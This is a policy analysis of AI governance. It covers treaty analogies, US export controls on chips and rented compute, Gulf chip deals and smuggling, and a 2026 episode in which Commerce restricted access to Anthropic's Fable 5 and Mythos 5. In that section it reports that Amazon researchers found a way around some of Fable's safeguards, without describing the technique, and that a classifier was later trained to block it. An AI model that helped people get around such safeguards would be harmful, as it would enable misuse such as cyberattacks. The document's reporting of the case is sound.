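Mahley's objection about counting applies less to frontier AI for now. The largest data centres are few and expensive and use a lot of electricity, which makes them more like chemical plants than biology laboratories. This could change as labs learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation need 289 days for the larger run, but 1,000 of them could finish the smaller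 one in about 90 days, so inspectors would have far more buildings to watch.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with lists of chemicals that members can change. An AI agreement could likewise forbid certain dangerous capabilities and use a compute threshold only to decide which labs must report, lowering the threshold over time. It would need a much faster procedure for making changes than the convention's. Members first added chemicals to the lists in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect and more than a year after someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

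### The price of staying out

A trade penalty for non-members looks easy to design for AI, because few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands supplied only members, a country outside the agreement would struggle to train frontier models. The penalty would do little to persuade China to join, however, because China already faces American chip restrictions and has responded by building up its own chip industry.

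Members could instead offer benefits, as the Montreal Protocol did through its fund. China might accept limits on its labs in exchange for access to more chips, and consent rights would give the supplier some say over how Chinese labs used them. Trump's reluctance to share American technology makes such an offer unlikely for now, and China would have to trust the supplier not to stop selling later.

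Penalising the United States would be harder still. The chemical treaty's trade ban put pressure on Washington because American companies had customers in member countries. Frontier labs also want foreign customers, and the EU could make access to its market depend on the United States joining. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold chipmaking machines and chips, but both rely on the United States for defence and would be reluctant to do so.

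## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

The United States uses export controls to decide who abroad may buy the most advanced AI chips, including chips made in Taiwan that never enter the United States. Since 19 November 2026 it has also claimed authority over who may rent computing power from those chips in foreign data centres.

### How American law follows a chip

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a contractor in Mexico builds it into a server, and a company in Malaysia installs the server in a data centre. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can claim authority over the chip at every stage after TSMC makes it.

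The seller first classifies the product. On the department's control list, advanced AI chips have the code 3A090 and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The classification depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's peak speed:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category.

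Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the destination, the customer and the intended use. The customer's headquarters can matter as much as its location. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The same law applies when the Mexican contractor sends the server on to Malaysia (a re-export) and when the Malaysian owner passes it to another company in Malaysia (an in-country transfer).

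American authority over TSMC's Taiwanese factory comes from the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses all three. An advanced chip also stays under American export controls after someone builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review (2026).

BIS needs Malaysia's consent to send officers into a data centre there, but it can fine a foreign company or put it on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from most American technology.

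### The controls from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, including the H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and on performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20. The government also wanted to limit China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes.

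In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. It divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them, according to Export Compliance Daily.
- Most other countries faced limits on quantity. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, roughly 1,700 advanced chips. A government could get better terms by reaching an understanding with Washington, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.
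- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the strictest controls.

The rule's middle tier would have offered many governments more chips in return for commitments. But after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

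The announcement left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without the required licences. On 31 May 2026, after a year of uncertainty, BIS confirmed that the headquarters requirement had remained in force since 2023.

### Selling the H200 to China

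The Trump administration has also loosened the controls on some older chips. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. It now considers each application individually. The H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, but a Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, does not.

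The seller must identify its customer's remote users in certain countries of concern, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains, and sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The chips must also pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects a 25% import tariff on them. This gives Washington a share of the sale even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

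Pillsbury points out that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports to China and to sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese lab might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but not for the same chips in Singapore. Beijing can also block the trade by telling Chinese companies not to buy. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the small quantities Washington had approved and did not know whether China would let them in.

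### What the November 2026 rule covers

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. As Chinese demand moved abroad, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS responded with a 132-page rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which it announced on 15 November and filed the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

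Under the new rule, anyone sending advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. About 20 countries besides China are under such an embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

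Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which share computing resources and workloads as a single system, even if the links are only digital. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer elsewhere trains or supplies models for a restricted company, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold by using a middleman.

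A seller counts as knowing of a prohibited use if it is aware that one is highly probable, so it cannot avoid asking. It must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

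The duty continues after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those in online shops, but not systems that generate text or images.

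Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the computing power. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports monthly to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the remote-access control has no such exemption. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence but would still need permission to rent large amounts of their computing power to a Chinese lab.

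The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese lab could in principle rent computing power in Texas without the licence it would need in Malaysia. Washington would have to use another law, such as IEEPA, to stop that.

Another part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* recounts that chips made by TSMC had already reached the Chinese company Huawei through intermediaries. The new rule gives factories fewer ways to show that a chip does not need a licence.

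Washington has also pressured host states. The rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Days before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Malaysia can enforce this requirement within its borders, and the information could help American officials.

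### Does the law cover a service?

WilmerHale doubts BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests officials thought they needed more power from Congress. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

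BIS can reasonably answer that it still requires the licence for the chip, and that export regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in how someone uses an item. This argument works best for chips that a seller shipped after the rule took effect, knowing that a Chinese lab would rent them. It is weaker for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, because their chips have neither moved nor changed use. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these data centres would break by continuing without a licence.

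BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. Under its reading of a 2023 control, a seller needed a licence if a restricted company would be a data centre's exclusive or main remote user, using more than half of its computing power. The bureau has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many could reply that they had relied on BIS's own advice.

A lawsuit would still face obstacles, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to seek public comments before issuing a rule and from most ordinary court review. A challenger would probably have to show that the bureau had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A Malaysian operator might prefer to apply for a licence, because it would depend on American suppliers even if it won in court.

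### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Fewer of the newer chips are enough. National Law Review calculated how many of each would exceed the threshold:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

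At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) would perform:

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The rented chips would need more than two years to do that much computation. A Chinese lab that stayed below the threshold at one data centre therefore could not repeat GPT-4's training run within a few months, and the largest runs now use far more compute.

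The comparison does not show that the lab could only build a model worse than GPT-4, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

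The 760 H100s could do this in a little over four months. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, so the run could take less time. The four-month estimate covers only the final training run, and a lab also needs computing power for experiments and serving customers.

The threshold also applies to each data centre or linked group rather than to the lab as a whole, so a Chinese lab could rent up to 12,000,000 TPP from each of several independent operators. The data centres would probably count as linked if the lab connected them for one large training run, but it could still use them separately for experiments or to run finished models. BIS would have to know about all the rentals to calculate the lab's total.

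### Chips in exchange for commitments in the Gulf

The United States can use chip licences to bargain with other governments, as it has with the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy for large data centres but need American permission to buy the best chips. In an early deal in 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

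Trump announced a much larger partnership in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. Plans include a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, part of it for OpenAI.

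Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 it announced plans to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. Its chief executive said it would not buy equipment from Huawei. The American and Saudi governments signed a strategic partnership on AI that November.

The licences came later and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in full. G42's allowance was about a third of its reported share for a single year, but 35,000 chips at 54,000 TPP each still come to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than 150 times the new threshold for renting to Chinese companies.

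An export licence does not show that the chips were delivered, but Microsoft has published some of the firmest figures on deliveries. In November 2025 it said that it had computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and new licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Because Microsoft is an American company and operates these chips itself, the US government has authority over the operator as well as the hardware.

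The Gulf deals give the United States a say over who may use the chips and how their owners must protect them, but their published terms do not limit the size of the models anyone trains. Washington could add such a limit to a future licence without a treaty, following the example of its consent rights over nuclear exports. It has more leverage before it approves a shipment than afterwards, which may explain why it has released the chips in stages. The host governments also gain influence as the data centres grow, because an American lab that depends on computing power in Abu Dhabi would not want the partnership to fail.

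### How many chips get through

Court cases prove that smuggling happens but give little idea of its scale. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in violation of the controls. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

A larger allegation concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that members of Congress later asked Jensen Huang about. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, some of which may have led to chips reaching China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Many of the chips may never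 have left those data centres, so the $12 billion is not an estimate of smuggling.

The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they would equal more than 180 data centres renting to Chinese companies at the new threshold. But the range is so wide that smuggling could have been either a minor or a major source of China's computing power. Chips scattered among many buyers also cannot easily be used to train one large model.

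### Whether the controls slowed Chinese labs

The American government has aimed to sustain its lead in chips and AI and slow China's progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The controls have probably partly succeeded. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He had a commercial interest in seeing the ban lifted, but Chinese companies' behaviour supports his claim. They would have had less reason to pay for data centres in Malaysia or risk smuggling if they could have bought enough good chips at home.

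The labs' results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls. V3's success shows that those controls left a large gap, but it is weaker evidence about the stricter ones that followed. Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones, but nobody knows how close they would be if they had been able to buy chips freely. The controls have also changed so often that no version has had a long, consistent trial.

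The companies arguing about the policy have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, argued for strict controls and said that Chinese chips had substantial production problems and used much more power. Huang, whose company wants to sell to China, called the controls a failure in 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese rivals. Both could be right, since the controls may deprive Chinese labs of several years of computing power while helping Chinese chipmakers win customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

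### Could the controls buy a wider agreement?

The United States has already loosened chip controls in exchange for concessions from China. In July 2025 it allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. That November, as part of a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a rule that would have extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on US restricted lists. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it (BIS, 2025). In return, China suspended some of its rare-earth controls.

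Trump still treats the controls as part of the wider relationship with China. He suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, Global News reported. That week he also said the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA.

So far, however, the United States has eased the controls in exchange for minerals, tariff relief and money. It has not publicly offered to ease them if China limits its labs, and such an offer is unlikely because Trump wants to keep the American lead.

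The November rule could give the United States more to offer in later negotiations with Beijing, though it may not have been planned for that purpose. According to VOA, Rush Doshi, a former China director on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

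China can retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If China restored the ban, Washington might have to relax some chip controls to get the minerals back, and would then have less to offer in exchange for limits on AI.

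If Trump wanted to trade chip sales for limits on Chinese labs, Congress may restrict his power to do so. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and lawmakers have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether Congress might block the sales after their labs had begun to comply with the limits.

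## When the controlled item is the model itself

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two finished AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, users everywhere, including in the United States, lost access to both. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls 18 days later without settling whether the law had allowed them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong protections against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

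Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company that a specific export now needs a licence. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

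Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed part of the order. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

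In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers, quick warnings about serious weaknesses and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases without giving details, so outsiders cannot tell which promises he had insisted on.

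### How using a model became an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in an analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick warned of this risk in the letter, according to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy.

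Both grounds have gaps. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had carried out the consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the facts behind the military intelligence finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be a good answer for an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b), but it doesn't explain how the department met the conditions in section 4817. A rule about military intelligence in a few named countries is also an odd basis for a ban that covered civilians in countries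 such as Norway.

The harder problem is what Anthropic was supposed to have exported. When a customer in Paris sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on a server and only the answer travels. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separated three things the government might have meant to control:

| Controlled item | Foreigners affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
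| The weights | People who receive a copy, and lab employees who work with them directly | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs | Users who obtain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as a cyberweapon | Justifies a ban on all use only if the lab's filters fail |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The law has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

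Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and required a licence for access to them. This brought in the deemed export rule, under which giving a foreigner access counts as an export to their home country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa uses Fable at a bank in Chicago, then on the department's theory Anthropic makes an export to Canada each time she does. The rule would not apply if she were a lawful permanent resident of the United States. She might not know she is using Fable, because the bank's software could pass her requests to it automatically. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to trace these hidden connections as well as direct logins.

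Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt "releases" any technology. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is that a foreign lab can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing. But the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, so the possibility of distillation may not make a chat with Fable one either.

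Sanctions law might have suited the purpose better in one respect, since the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", and a model's answers might qualify.

Is-informed letters are routine in the chip trade, but Mayer Brown's lawyers identify three new things here: the department treated a whole model as a controlled item, treated remote access to it as an export, and applied the military intelligence rule to every foreigner in the world. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export, and those opinions were still on its website.

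Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, before any court had ruled on it, which may have left the judge with nothing to decide. The department's legal theory still appears to be untested. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. A lab losing sales every day has good reason to choose the faster route, so the government may be able to use the same theory again without having to defend it in court.

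### The earlier control on weights

The Biden administration had tried a narrower approach with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule, better known for its limits on chips, also required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the developer had published them for anyone to download. Trusted companies had exemptions. Under this rule Anthropic might have needed permission to install a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but a customer there could still have used it over the internet while it ran on a server in the United States.

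A lab could also work out in advance whether the rule covered its model, because it knows roughly how much compute it has used. The June 2026 order gave other labs no such test. But a compute threshold doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work, which was the department's concern about Fable.

Companies were due to comply with the control on weights from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the whole rule. Lawyers still disagree about its status. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the controls on models exist but the government is not enforcing them. If he is right, the department could revive them faster than it could write new ones.

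### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. Besides providing for voluntary testing, the order invites labs to work with officials to choose their first trusted users. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities and fix them.

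In July a White House official told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing. But in the text published in the Federal Register, the clause on licensing applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law, so he did not contradict the order's wording, but he did roughly what its drafters had said they were avoiding.

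The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and, on 26 June, gave the model to partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Department staff tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

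The same White House official denied that the administration had cleared the launch: "No such permission is required or granted." This seems formally right, since OpenAI described its staged release as voluntary and no licence requirement for GPT-5.6 is publicly known. But OpenAI made its decision while a government order was keeping Anthropic's main product offline. Kessler was more candid at the July hearing, where he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

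### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

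Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. In its own tests, older and weaker models could find the same software flaws, and even its small Haiku model could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

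The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter saying that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the company wanted its product back, and officials may have had classified evidence. Officials have not published any evaluation that would let outsiders compare Fable with its rivals.

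The government's dispute with Anthropic made its motives for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, according to Rozenshtein. A foreign government that relied on American controls to contain dangerous models would want to know that the United States applied them to every lab.

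Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, they would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism.

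A regulator with such a statute could have ordered a smaller remedy. Anthropic's eventual repair blocked one kind of request and left the rest of Fable running, and the regulator might have required that on the first evening. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complained that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate response when it finds one.

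### Allies find out from the news

British government testers had helped Anthropic examine Fable's safeguards before its release. Published accounts of the order mention no exception for them or for any allied government. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on restoring access for international partners. Those partners therefore still depended on Washington's approval after the formal licence requirement had ended.

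The sharpest public reactions came from politicians outside government. Bruno Retaillau, a former French interior minister running for president, spoke of a nation that others could unplug overnight. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using or testing the model when a foreign government switched it off. The European Commission had already proposed measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened an existing campaign. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis thought Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost the models too, but the effect on a British hospital was the same as if the order had been aimed at Europe.

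Americans might not lose access next time. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer reads as an attempt to comply with the order. If labs can tell foreign users from American ones, an American government could cut off the rest of the world without angering voters and companies at home, so it might be more willing to do it.

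The order did little to limit what Anthropic could build, since its American staff could have carried on training models. Washington showed that it could cut off foreigners' access to a model within an evening, but that power would be little help to a government that had promised Beijing to stop the model's development.

### China's controls on technology, companies and staff

China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 it added speech recognition, some kinds of text analysis, and systems that recommend content to users based on their data. Trump had just ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the new entries gave Beijing a say over any sale that included the app's recommendation algorithm.

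Beijing has also tried to keep companies and people from leaving. Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The following month China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

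The American order depended on who was using a model, while the Chinese measures protect the knowledge needed to make one. China has less use for an order like Lutnick's because several of its best labs release their weights for free. The catalogue's 2020 entries do not mention large language models, and Beijing has not publicly used the catalogue to stop a lab from publishing one.

### Models that nobody can recall

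Lutnick could have Fable switched off because Anthropic kept every copy on servers it controlled or rented. No company can do this once it has published a model's weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

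Running the copy takes far less hardware than training the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the whole model with some room to spare. The November rule on rented computing power starts to apply at about 760 H100s in one data centre. A foreign user could therefore run a published model for a small group on far fewer chips than the rule's threshold.

American export law mostly accepts this. Published software generally falls outside the regulations, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the 2025 control did not cover open-weight models because nobody could contain them after publication. Anthropic might have tried a similar argument for Fable, which was widely available, but it had sold access to the model without publishing it.

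Open weights also weakened the reason for restricting Fable. One of the models that matched it in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The cybersecurity experts say Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. If they are right, an order like Lutnick's keeps foreigners from downloading a similar model for a few months at most, and in the meantime it takes a useful tool away from people who defend computer systems.

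A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the new model would expose. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners for roughly this reason. The delay works only while every lab with a comparable model keeps its weights private, and the US government cannot ensure that alone, because Chinese labs are under the Chinese government's authority.

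## Licensing and market access: which state decides

When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Fable in June 2026, it controlled who could use a finished model. Governments could also require a lab to get permission before it starts a training run or continues one past a set size, before it releases the finished model to outsiders as a service or as downloadable weights, or before it does business in a particular country.

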